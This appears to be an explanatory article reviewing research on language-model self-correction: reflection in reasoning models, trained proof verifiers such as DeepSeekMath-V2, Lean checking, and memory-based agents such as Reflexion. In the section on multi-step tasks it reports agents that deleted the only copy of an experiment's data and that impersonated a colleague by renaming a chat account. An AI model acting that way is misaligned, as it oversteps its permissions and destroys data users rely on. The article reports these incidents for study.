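Tsui's measurements inside two small models suggest that both matter. He calculated the average difference in a model's internal activity between errors in its own turn and errors in the user's turn. He then shifted the activity towards the user-turn pattern while the model processed its own error. On school math, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random shift of the same size did nothing. "Wait" also helped both models but hardly moved their activity in that direction, so it must work in some other way.

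### When a model rechecks and agrees with itself

Reasoning models, which reason at length before they answer, often produce "Wait" without prompting. Tsui found their blind spot was small and sometimes negative. When its own turn contained an error, Qwen3-14B reached the right answer 11.7% of the time with reasoning mode off and 84.3% with it on. Adding "Wait" with the mode off raised this to 86.8%.

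In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied whether reasoning models do well because they keep catching their mistakes. They examined 3,427 solutions from each of eight models, on five sets of competition and other math problems. They used another language model to find every place where a solution reached a possible final answer, and counted the text between one such answer and the next as a reflection. People who checked a sample judged 94% of these extractions correct.

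More than 90% of reflections kept the existing answer, right or wrong. In most cases, under 2% replaced a wrong answer with a right one. Reflections made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the text, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

The 2% figure understates the value of rechecking, because many of the answers were already right and a good check should confirm them. Kang and colleagues also stopped Qwen3-8B when it reached its first possible answer, and its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. Continuing had therefore corrected a net fifth or so of the problems it would otherwise have got wrong. Stopping early reduced the text by 30%, so whether to do it depends on how much the extra right answers matter.

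The count also leaves out corrections a model makes before it first reaches an answer. A reasoning model might fix several mistakes in its working, reach an answer, and then write a page confirming it. This would explain how such models can recover from the errors Tsui planted but rarely change their own answers.

*Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that many uses of "Wait" introduce a passage that only reaffirms earlier work. The models tended to give the first word of these passages a lower probability than the first word of other reflections. Blocking "Wait" wherever its probability was low shortened the output of five reasoning models by 8.4% to 18.7%, with almost no loss of accuracy. Adding "Wait" helps a model that would otherwise stop, but adding more does little for a model that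 already rechecks its work.

### Repeating the same fault in an open-ended task

Unlike math problems, many requests have countless acceptable answers that only have to follow a few rules. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to write new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test without copying existing items. The test uses questions that bring a wrong answer to mind first. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

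Three language models judged the 256 first attempts and found only 59 valid. The model that had written a failed question then explained what had gone wrong, gave itself advice and tried again. This wasn't fully intrinsic self-correction, because the outside judges had already identified the failures, which the model would have to do itself in an ordinary loop.

The share of valid questions rose from 23.0% to 44.1%, but 85.4% of the failed retries had the same kind of fault as before. Because a few faults were very common, many would repeat by chance, and Weatherhead and colleagues estimated that rate at 74.7%. The failed retries therefore repeated faults more often than chance would predict, but only by about 11 points.

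Retrying without reflection worked about as well as retrying with keywords or step-by-step instructions. Retries with written explanations did better on average, but the advantage wasn't statistically significant for six of the eight models. Much of the improvement probably came from trying again. The results are also uncertain because the judges agreed only moderately with human raters.

A model can state a rule and still break it. For example, OpenAI's o4-mini chose a well-known riddle about lily pads that double every day, reasoning that it wasn't part of the test, when in fact it was. On the second attempt, the model chose the same riddle and gave the same justification. Weatherhead and colleagues note that models can list the test's original questions when asked, so the model probably had access to this knowledge.

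### What each cause predicts

Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. Developers usually finish training a chat model on examples of good answers, which rarely include a mistake followed by a correction. In five widely used collections, the typical example contained no words such as "Wait" or "However" that might introduce a correction. In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other.

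Tsui then trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning collections, and the blind spot shrank by 76.0%. On school math, accuracy rose from 1.9% to 36.3% when the error was in the model's own turn and fell from 65.2% to 55.6% when it was in the user's turn. Both changes narrowed the gap, but most of the narrowing came from the rise. More than 98% of the examples weren't about mathematics, so the model probably learned a habit of rechecking rather than new mathematics.

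Kang and colleagues' results complicate this explanation. They trained two small models on solutions that contained more or fewer reflections. Training on the most reflections gave accuracy about 4 points higher than training on the fewest, but 3.75 of those points came from better first answers. Changing the share of examples in which a reflection fixed a mistake, from none to all, made no clear difference. After a wrong answer, the chance that the next one was right stayed between 3.6% and 5.9%. Examples of rechecking may teach a model to keep going without making it much better at finding its own errors.

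Another possible cause is familiarity. Earlier research that Khullar and colleagues describe found that models give higher ratings to text they find more predictable, and a model's own writing is predictable to it. The causes lead to different expectations about what would help:

| Cause of the missed error | The same model in a fresh context | Another model | A changed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
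| Missing knowledge | No help | Helps if it knows more | No help |
| Training on polished answers | Helps, because the answer is now something to respond to | Helps for the same reason | Helps if it starts a recheck |
| Conversational role | Helps | Helps, but no more than a fresh context | Little help while the answer stays in the model's turn |
| Familiarity of its own text | No help | Helps | Little help |

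The leniency in the patch ratings seems to require both that the model wrote the text and that the text appears in the model's own turn. Familiarity alone can't explain it, because GPT-5's patches were just as familiar to it in a new conversation, where it judged them accurately. Conversational role alone can't explain it either, because Claude Sonnet 4 stayed strict about GPT-5's patches when they appeared in its own turn. If both are needed, using either a new conversation or another model should remove the leniency. Another model may also know something the first one doesn't, but two models trained on similar text can share a misconception, such as the belief that every fourth year is a leap year.

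*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested the fresh context on more ordinary work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 programs, technical documents and presentation scripts, and Song planted five errors in each. The model then reviewed them either in the session where it had written them or in a new session that contained only the finished text. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of reported problems that were real with the share of real errors found.

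The fresh review scored 28.6%, and a second review in the original session scored 21.7%, a statistically significant difference. A single review in the original session scored 27.1%, too close to the fresh review's score to show a clear difference. An earlier version of the paper reported a clear advantage for the fresh review over the single review as well, but Song withdrew that claim after finding that it depended on one of the three runs and on records from another that he couldn't verify.

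Even the remaining result is uncertain, because the model reviewed the Korean work in Korean in the original session but in English in the new one, which could have affected both the reviews and the scoring. Opening a new session takes so little effort that it is still worth trying when someone wants a second review, although the reviewer in the new session missed 73% of the planted errors in Song's test.

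## Can training make self-critique reliable?

Developers can try to teach a language model to critique its own work by giving it outside feedback on many answers during training, then asking it to review new answers without feedback. Similarly, a student whose teacher has marked hundreds of her proofs can catch some of her own mistakes in an exam, because the marking has changed how she reads her work.

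This still counts as intrinsic self-correction, because the model receives no signal about the new answer. Whether it answers the sceptics' objection depends on how well it works and what the training has to include.

### How DeepSeekMath-V2 learned to mark proofs

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a DeepSeek model that writes mathematical proofs and judges them. Developers had usually trained models on mathematics by rewarding correct final answers. But a model can reach a correct answer through a bad argument, and a proof problem may have no final answer to check. Models trained on final answers also often approved proofs with obvious flaws.

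Suppose the problem is to prove that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n. One attempt lists the first five values, 0, 6, 24, 60 and 120, and ends with the claim that the pattern continues. The claim is true, but five cases don't prove it. A second attempt factors the expression into (n − 1)n(n + 1) and includes the fact that at least one of three consecutive numbers is even, but omits the fact that one of them is a multiple of 3.

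Shao and colleagues gave a complete proof a score of 1, a sound argument with a missing detail 0.5, and an argument with a fatal gap 0. On this scale, the first attempt would score 0 and the second would probably score 0.5.

The researchers collected 17,503 contest problems, had an existing DeepSeek model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of the proofs. They then trained a verifier to list a proof's faults and predict its score, using reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward outputs more likely. The reward was 1 minus the gap between the verifier's score and the experts'.

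With this reward, the verifier would earn full marks for giving the five-case attempt a 0 even if its analysis falsely claimed that 60 isn't divisible by 6. To fix this, the experts also graded the verifier's written analyses, and Shao and colleagues used those grades to train a meta-verifier, which checks whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade raised the average quality of the analyses, as measured by the meta-verifier itself, from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores.

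Shao and colleagues first trained the generator, which writes the proofs, using the verifier's score for each proof as the reward. When they asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. It could, however, repair flaws that the verifier pointed out. Learning to write better proofs had not made it assess them strictly, much as GPT-5 was lenient towards patches it had written in the same turn.

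### Why admitting a flaw pays

Shao and colleagues then rewarded the generator for its assessment as well as its proof:

```
R = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s' − s|) × m
```

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s' is the generator's own score for it, and m is the meta-verifier's grade for the written assessment. A response in the wrong format earns nothing. The table works through the divisibility problem, assuming m is 1, the highest grade.

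| Proof | Generator's own score | Reward for the proof | Reward for the assessment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five cases only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Five cases only | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| One detail missing | 1 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| One detail missing | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| Complete | 0 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Complete | 1 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 1.00 |

A generator that can't prove the claim beyond the five cases earns up to 0.24 if it admits this and nothing if it denies it. A complete proof earns at least 0.76 whatever the generator writes about it, so the best strategy is to find and fix the flaw before claiming success, rather than submit a bad proof and admit the flaw.

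Under this formula, though, giving itself a 1 can be the generator's best choice even when it is far from certain. Suppose it estimates that its proof has a 60% chance of being complete and a 40% chance of being fatally flawed. The expected reward for the self-assessment is 0.144 if it gives the proof a 1, at most 0.12 if it gives a 0.5, and at most 0.096 if it gives a 0. A self-awarded 1 may therefore mean only that the proof is more likely right than wrong, although the prompt tells the generator to give that score only when it can find no fault.

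As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to spot, and the verifier needed new training examples to catch them. Shao and colleagues had the verifier analyse each new proof many times and used meta-verification to check any faults it reported. Each proof received the lowest score that enough confirmed analyses supported, or a 1 if no analysis found a real fault. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human marking entirely. Human judgements influenced those rounds only through the models that had learned from them.

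### What the training achieved

The final model both writes and checks proofs. On 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Shao and colleagues let it revise each proof until it gave the proof a perfect score or had made eight attempts. Average quality rose substantially as they allowed more attempts. When the model used its own scores to choose the best of 32 final proofs for each problem, the chosen proofs were much better than the average.

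However, DeepSeek's own verifier graded those results, and the generator was trained to satisfy versions of that verifier. Any flaw that the verifier habitually missed would have gone uncorrected in training and undetected in the test. The same caveat applies to the model's lead over GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 problems of Chinese league standard, where each model had one attempt at a time.

Mathematicians graded the contest results. The model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad. It also fully solved four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and earned partial credit on another. On the 2024 Putnam, a hard contest for American and Canadian undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, and the best human score was 90.

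They also took a great deal of checking. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times, for a total of 4,096 analyses before it revised anything. It then paired the 64 best proofs with eight analyses each and wrote up to 512 revisions in a round, for at most 16 rounds. The search could stop early only when a proof passed all 64 analyses.

Repeated checks help if the model sometimes notices a flaw. If each check independently has a 10% chance of catching it, the chance that all 64 miss it is about 0.1%. But 64 checks are no better than one for a flaw the model never recognises. Shao and colleagues report that the fully solved problems passed every check and that the model usually identified the real faults in the proofs it couldn't finish, so flaws it never recognises seem to have been rare in these contests.

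It is hard to say how much of this the self-assessment training contributed, because Shao and colleagues didn't run the same search with a generator that had learned only from proof scores. Huang and Yang had also solved five of the six Olympiad problems with prompts alone, using models they hadn't trained themselves.

This answers the sceptics fairly well on one point. Training can give a model the skill to check a proof, even though the model's critique still adds no new evidence, because the proof's validity, like the factors of 8,051, can be worked out from what is already on the page. Training can't supply the novelist's birth year unless the year is in the training data.

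The sceptics have a better case about where the skill comes from. DeepSeek's generator needed a separate verifier to become a good judge of its own proofs, and the verifier needed marks from mathematicians. Training therefore depended on outside feedback, even though each answer didn't require it.

### Training on whether the second attempt worked

Expert grading is expensive, and some methods use only a signal that an attempt succeeded or failed. SCoRe (Kumar and colleagues, 2024) was an early method that used multi-turn reinforcement learning to teach models to correct themselves. *Reflect, Retry, Reward* (Bensal, Jamil and colleagues, 2025) trained the model's written reflection directly.

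In one training method, a model attempted a task and a program checked the result. After a failure, the model wrote a short explanation of what had gone wrong, then tried again with that explanation in its context. If the second attempt succeeded, the training rewarded the explanation but not the new answer. The aim was to teach the model to reflect well in general.

One task was to combine given numbers into an equation that produces a target number. For example, 4, 73, 4 and 23 can make 76 as 4 × (4 × 23 − 73). Arithmetic is enough to check the result. The other was to choose a software tool and fill in its inputs, and the program compared the choice and inputs with a known answer. The table gives six of the ten results. The last two columns, calculated from the published scores, show the share of first-attempt failures that the second attempt fixed.

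| Model and task | First attempt, untrained (%) | First attempt, trained (%) | Failures fixed, untrained (%) | Failures fixed, trained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B, tools | 66.4 | 72.2 | 8.9 | 18.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tools | 64.9 | 68.7 | 17.1 | 19.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, tools | 47.5 | 52.9 | 5.1 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, equations | 6.0 | 34.9 | 4.5 | 15.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, equations | 31.7 | 41.6 | 9.2 | 14.9 |
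| Llama 3.1 8B, equations | 2.2 | 8.8 | 2.5 | 9.9 |

In all ten cases, training raised the share of failures that the models fixed, but the highest share was only about 20%. As in experiments with oracle labels, the program asked for a second attempt only after a failure, so the test doesn't show whether a model would leave a right answer alone. It is also unclear how much the explanations helped, because there was no comparison in which the models tried again without them.

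The models' first attempts, made without any outside signal, also improved, although the training never rewarded them. Bensal and colleagues suggest that practice at reflecting improved the models' reasoning in general. Similarly, when Kang and colleagues trained models on solutions with more reflections, most of the gain came from better first answers.

Scores on other tests don't support the broader idea that the models learned to reason better in general. If they had, their scores on school and competition mathematics should have improved somewhat, but the changes ranged from −2.1 to +0.8 points. The models may mostly have learned how to do equation puzzles and tool calls. Bensal and colleagues present the small changes in mathematics scores as good news, because training on one task can damage a model's other abilities.

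### What a proof checker adds

By late 2026, AI systems were producing proofs faster than mathematicians could read them. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A sign error broke the argument in one, and the other two depended on the same construction. In *On mass-produced math* (2026), Leech, Fraser and Grietzer count another 14 that needed repairs, which they consider normal for frontier mathematics.

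Only three of the 722 manuscripts were withdrawn, but most had been public for just a day. A careful reread should catch a sign error, since finding one requires no knowledge the reader lacks, but a reader who expects the line to be right can miss the error however many times they reread it.

Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, doesn't depend on such expectations. A small program at its core accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, so it rejects small errors, such as a wrong sign, as well as wrong ideas. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, reports that none of the three withdrawn manuscripts came with Lean code. About 45% of the 722 manuscripts included it.

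The main benefit for a refinement loop is that the checker almost never accepts a wrong proof. False acceptances don't accumulate over a long search, as they can when a model judges its own work, so a program can try thousands of proofs and stop at the first one that passes. The model doesn't need to be a good critic, as long as it sometimes writes a correct proof.

This allows people to trust proofs that nobody could review by reading. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, that he found with the company's model Claude. He released it as about 17 million lines of Lean.

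Someone still has to check that the computer has proved the right thing. Xena gives a flawed attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more, but the code uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero. This makes the coded statement false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed but would reject any attempt to prove it.

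A more troublesome mistake produces a statement that is true but weaker than the one in the paper. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main result, though OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did. One paper announces a proof of Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only one of the paper's corollaries. Reading a statement usually takes far less work than checking its proof, but some statements rely on long definitions. A Lean version of one famous classification theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of them, and Xena had not met anyone who had carefully checked the definitions of the most complicated objects.

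Like the leap-year test, a Lean proof covers only what is in the code. A model that both translates the theorem into Lean and writes the proof can misread the theorem in both steps.

### Reviewing proofs that no computer has checked

Many proofs exist only in ordinary mathematical prose, so a model's review still matters. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, writes that models, like human authors, accept their own proofs as correct, and that self-checking reduces errors "only mildly". Liu helped develop OSVerify, a system in which one agent flags possible errors in a proof and another decides whether each is real and whether it matters. DeepSeek's verifier and meta-verifier divide the work similarly.

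OSVerify found a significant mistake in each of 11 OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions still held. In another case, 12 rounds of checking by Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no errors in a draft proof of a number theory conjecture. OSVerify, running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, then found one. A developer of the system chose these cases to report, but they still show that very strong models can repeatedly miss a real error.

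Liu also reports results for OSVerify with the open model gpt-oss-120b on sets of correct and incorrect proofs. Each figure is the share of incorrect proofs that a method rejected while rejecting no more than 5% of the correct ones.

| Method | Putnam problems | Hard2Verify | First Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judgement by the model | 0 | 54.4 | 0 |
| Vote over 16 judgements | 38.4 | 69.2 | 35.9 |
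| OSVerify | 70.4 | 84.7 | 58.0 |
| OSVerify with a trained second agent | 89.6 | 83.2 | 62.3 |

The zeros mean that the model could stay within the limit on false alarms only by approving everything. Reorganising the review helped on all three sets, without any training. Training the second agent with reinforcement learning then added 19 points on the Putnam problems but only four on First Proof, a set of problems from mathematicians' current research that was excluded from the training data. First Proof has 59 incorrect proofs, so four points is two or three proofs. The score on Hard2Verify fell slightly.

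### Tasks without an agreed standard

A skill that weakens between undergraduate contests and research mathematics may weaken further outside mathematics. One reason is that a model trained to judge proofs can learn what good proofs look like instead of what makes them valid. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues found signs of this when they trained Qwen3-30B to match human verdicts on proofs (*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, 2025).

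Before training, 23% of the contest proofs the model approved with a standard prompt were correct, compared with 54% after training. Mahdavi and colleagues then gave it solutions to 19 hard problems with numerical answers, half of which ended in the right number. The share of approved solutions with the right number rose from 60% before training to 63% after, which is within normal variation. The trained model also approved only 17% of the solutions with the right number, down from 67%.

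Approving a solution that reaches a wrong number is always a mistake, but rejecting one that reaches the right number can be justified if the reasoning is bad. Training had made the judge much stricter but not clearly better at avoiding approving wrong answers, and Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that it had learned to spot stylistic faults such as missing justifications. Without any training, a stricter prompt had raised the share of approved proofs that were correct to 58%.

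Style can predict the verdicts in such data surprisingly well. Mahdavi and colleagues tested a simple rule on the collection that supplied the training examples. It rejected any problem containing the word "triangle" and approved the rest only if they contained a row of three dashes. The rule matched the human verdict 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1 did. Models are often wrong about geometry, and some of the strongest ones separate the parts of a proof with dashes.

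DeepSeek's meta-verifier gives some protection against this, because the verifier has to name a real fault. This requirement works for proofs because mathematicians largely agree on what a fault is. For example, anyone who knows the rules can confirm that checking five cases doesn't prove a claim about every whole number.

Suppose a model writes a speech for a colleague's retirement party, then criticizes the opening as too formal. Guests would disagree about that, so a meta-verifier has no fact to confirm. Developers could still collect ratings and train the model to predict them, but it would learn those raters' taste. That would help users who share that taste, but it might make the model more confident in its criticism when a user doesn't.

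Much ordinary work can be checked only in part. In a market report, for example, a reader can check whether the totals add up and can usually tell whether a conclusion follows from the figures. Training could plausibly make a model better at reviewing those parts, but it would help less with judging whether the client will find the report persuasive.

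## The case for keeping feedback when a task takes many steps

Training carries feedback from old answers to new ones by changing a model's weights. An agent can also carry feedback forward in a text file. After a failed attempt, it writes down what it learned, and the program that runs it adds the note to the prompt for the next attempt.

Self-Refine keeps no such notes. Those in favor of keeping feedback argue that doing so matters a great deal when a task takes many steps and the agent gets several attempts.

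### Why a single prompt loses little

Du writes that a one-shot translation tool "barely needs" memory. When a model translates a letter, it can access the original and its whole draft, so it can check any line at any time. If a critique identifies a clumsy sentence, the model can rewrite that sentence or start the letter again, and the reader never sees the clumsy version. Once the user accepts the translation, the model won't translate that letter again, so the critique can't improve a later attempt.

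*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) divides an agent's situation into its context, which holds the information it has gathered, and the state of the outside world. A program can always restore an earlier context by deleting the later text, but it can only partly restore the world. A refinement loop changes only the context until it delivers its answer.

### What changes when a task has many steps

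An agent's actions do change the world, and some are harder to undo than others. Zhai and colleagues sort them into four classes:

| Class | What undoing it takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Nothing, because the action changed nothing | Reading a file |
| Reversible | An exact opposite action | Creating a file |
| Compensable | Another action that makes up for it | Sending an email, then a correction |
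| Irreversible | No remedy exists, or it costs too much | Deleting data that has no backup |

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project. It cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark still scored the task as solved. No critique could recover the data, but a note about the mistake might have stopped the agent from repeating it.

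An agent also has to act to get information. It can't see inside a closed cupboard, and thinking for longer won't reveal what is there. This resembles the case of the novelist's birth year, except that the agent can open the cupboard and look. The contents are outside feedback, and if the program wipes the record of them, the agent has to repeat the action.

The effects of a mistake may also take a long time to appear. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. A critique of the last step would find little wrong, because waiting is sensible after asking a question and the error was dozens of steps earlier.

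Wang and colleagues used Claude to annotate 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems. The median fault came 18% of the way through a run, and the median gap between the fault and the visible failure was 67% of the run. In a 50-step run, that would mean a mistake at step 9 and a failure more than 30 steps later. The gap is this long partly because they counted a failure as visible only when the system gave its final bad output or the run ended. But in 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

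Rahman and colleagues had people mark the first mistake in a larger collection of 2,518 agent runs, covering software, computer use and science. After a first mistake, the agents solved the task only 30.5% of the time, and in 38.5% of runs they never noticed the error. A step was roughly 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong.

Recovery sometimes depended more on feedback than on noticing the mistake. Software agents often didn't notice their mistakes but recovered anyway, because failed commands and tests led them to correct their work. Agents operating computers noticed more of their errors but stayed stuck without that kind of feedback.

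Restarting after an early mistake also erases whatever the agent learned from the failure. Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. Du imagines a debugging assistant with no memory between sessions that retries on Monday the same fix that broke the software on Friday.

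### Ten drawers

A small example shows how much a record of past failures can help. An object is equally likely to be in any of ten closed drawers. The agent may open one drawer per trial. If it picks the wrong one, the trial ends and the experimenter closes the drawer without moving the object.

An agent with no memory that picks at random has a one in ten chance in every trial. If T is the average number of trials it needs, then it always uses one trial, and nine times out of ten it is back where it started:

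```
T = 1 + 0.9 × T
T = 10
```

An agent that remembers which drawers it has opened never repeats one. It is equally likely to find the object on its first, second or any later trial up to the tenth, so the average is

```
(1 + 2 + ... + 10) / 10 = 5.5
```

The averages don't show how long the search can take in the worst cases. The agent with memory always finishes within ten trials, but the agent without memory has a 35% chance of still searching after ten trials and a 12% chance after 20.

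Picking uniformly at random is also the best that an agent can do without memory, and a language model may well favor some drawers over others. If it opens the top drawer half the time and splits its other choices evenly among the remaining nine, the average rises to 16.4 trials. If it always opens the top drawer, it never finds an object that is in any other drawer.

The useful memory here is a list of results, "Drawers 2, 5 and 8 are empty", rather than a critique that explains what went wrong. The list raises the chance that each remaining drawer holds the object from one in ten to one in seven. Du describes an agent's memory as a belief state, a summary of the past that stands in for the parts of the world the agent can't see. The list of empty drawers is a belief state in this sense.

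Memory helps less when more of the drawers hold a suitable object. The next table shows the average number of trials when there are several such drawers.

| Drawers with a suitable object | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.8 |

The example also assumes that the object stays in the same drawer. If the experimenter moved it between trials, a list of empty drawers would be useless. And if the agent wrongly listed the drawer holding the object as empty, it would skip that drawer in every later trial.

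Real agents do get stuck in this way, even within a single trial. In *RLiD* (2026), a small model played ALFWorld, the household simulation, with a prompt that included only its last two steps. In most of the failed runs that the researchers inspected, the agent kept revisiting the same three or four places for most of its 50 steps and left other cabinets unopened. The researchers then had a program keep a list of visited and unvisited places and add it to the prompt, so the model didn't have to reflect on anything. Its success rate on new tasks rose from 91.8% to 97.8%.

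### How Reflexion keeps its lessons

The best-known argument for keeping feedback comes from the 2023 Reflexion paper by Shinn and colleagues. They call Self-Refine effective but "limited to single-generation reasoning tasks", meaning tasks a model completes by producing one piece of text.

Reflexion has an actor that attempts the task, an evaluator that scores the attempt, and a self-reflection model that explains the result. The actor and the self-reflection model are both language models, and the evaluator can be one too. In plain notation:

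```
attempt:   τ_t  = Actor(task, mem)
score:     r_t  = Evaluator(τ_t)
reflect:   sr_t = Reflect(τ_t, r_t, mem)
store:     mem  = the most recent lessons, including sr_t
```

Here τ_t is the trajectory of trial t, r_t is its score, sr_t is the written lesson, and mem is the memory. The score can be as simple as "success" or "fail". In the reflection step, the model is supposed to turn that one word into advice by identifying which action caused the failure and what the agent should have done instead. Shinn and colleagues usually kept between one and three lessons, because the models of the time could process only a limited amount of text. When the memory was full, each new lesson replaced the oldest.

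One of their ALFWorld tasks was to examine a mug with a desk lamp, in a room with two desks, six drawers, six shelves and some other furniture. In the first trial, the agent searched the drawers and then went to desk 1, which had a mug and a lamp. It took the mug and decided to look for a lamp, although it was standing next to one. It went to desk 2, which had no lamp, wrote that it had found one, and twice tried to switch it on. Both times, the simulation returned "Nothing happens", and the trial failed.

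The agent then wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug. It added that the lamp was on desk 1 and that it would go there next time. In the second trial, it went straight to desk 1, took the mug, turned on the lamp and completed the task.

The lesson helped, but its explanation of the earlier failure seems to be wrong. In the successful trial, the agent again picked up the mug before using the lamp, so the order can't have been the problem. It had failed because it walked away from the lamp and then tried to use one that didn't exist. The useful part of the lesson was the lamp's location, which is the same kind of information as a list of empty drawers. It was useful only because the reset put the lamp back on the same desk.

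### Reflexion's results in 2023

Shinn and colleagues ran Reflexion on 134 ALFWorld tasks, using GPT-3 as the actor. Under a simple rule, the agent gave up on an attempt if it took more than 30 actions or kept repeating an action and getting the same response. Over 12 trials, it completed 130 of the tasks, an improvement of 22 percentage points over the same kind of agent without lessons.

This is a fairly good test of memory. The agent without lessons also got a reset and a new trial whenever the rule called for one, so extra attempts can't explain the difference. It stopped improving between the sixth and seventh trials, while the agent with lessons kept solving new tasks. Shinn and colleagues found that memory helped when the agent could identify an early mistake in a long trajectory, and when a room had too many places to search in one trial.

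Newer models have less room for this improvement. In *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (2026), a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model completed 87.3% of 134 ALFWorld tasks in one attempt with no stored memory, and 91.8% with Reflexion and up to three attempts. A 14-billion-parameter version improved from 72.4% to 79.9%. The extra attempts must account for some of each gain.

ALFWorld also fits the drawer example unusually well. According to *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (2026), an agent can solve it with a fixed search order and one observed fact about each container. A high score therefore shows that an agent can keep track of where it has looked, but gives little evidence of how it would do on tasks that require a subtler lesson.

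Shinn and colleagues tested two kinds of memory on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. When retrying a question, one version of the agent saw only the record of its last attempt, while the other also wrote a reflection on it. Adding the reflection raised the score by 8 percentage points. Agents with no memory never solved a question in a later trial after failing it in the first, even though their sampling was somewhat random.

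This comparison shows only that a written lesson can be more useful than the raw record when a model retries a question. It isn't evidence about long tasks, because the model received the relevant text with each question and answered in one go, with no actions to choose and no information to find.

Shinn and colleagues also tested Reflexion on WebShop, a simulated online store where the agent has to find and buy a product that matches a customer's request. They stopped after four trials on 100 requests because they saw no sign of improvement, and the agent's lessons weren't helpful either. They point out that in ALFWorld the agent can see which actions are available, so it can move on to one it hasn't tried. In WebShop, it has to think of a different search query, and it wasn't inventive enough to do so.

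The failure may have been due to the model as much as the method. *VRL-Bench* (2026) gave agents six trials per task. On WebShop, Reflexion beat plain retrying by 16 points with GPT-5.4 nano but did worse than it with GLM-4.7-FlashX.

### Separating memory from outside signals

In most of the Reflexion experiments, the agent had both a memory and a signal from outside the model, so either could be responsible for the better results.

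On HotpotQA, the signal was an oracle label from the answer key, so the score could only rise. GPT-4's score rose from 68% to 80% when it had the relevant text and from 39% to 51% when it had to search Wikipedia for it. These gains combine the effects of memory, extra attempts and the key. Reflection's 8-point advantage over keeping the last trajectory is better evidence that reflection helps, because both versions had the key.

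Shinn and colleagues separated the effects of reflection and testing more directly on 50 hard problems in Rust, a programming language whose compiler gives detailed error messages. GPT-4 wrote its own tests and ran its programs against them. The table shows the results when the researchers removed the tests, the reflection or both.

| Tests | Written reflection | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
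| No | No | 60 |
| No | Yes | 52 |
| Yes | No | 60 |
| Yes | Yes | 68 |

Reflection without tests made the results worse, because the agent couldn't tell when a program was already right and broke some working programs by continuing to edit them. Adding only tests didn't help, because the agent failed to fix the errors they exposed. Only the combination beat the plain model. Each 8-point difference is just four problems, so the exact sizes mean little, but the pattern fits the earlier evidence on self-critique.

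The quality of the feedback also matters. Reflexion raised GPT-4's score from 80% to 91% on HumanEval, a set of Python problems, but lowered it from 80% to 77% on MBPP, another such set. Only 1.4% of the HumanEval programs that passed GPT-4's own tests were wrong, compared with 16.3% on MBPP. When a wrong program passed, the agent submitted it and stopped, so it never wrote a lesson that could have helped it fix the mistake.

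In the *DecompGym* benchmark (2026), models design algorithms that break up optimisation problems, and outside checks accept or reject the result. Retries with reflection succeeded 66% of the time, compared with 39% for retries from scratch.

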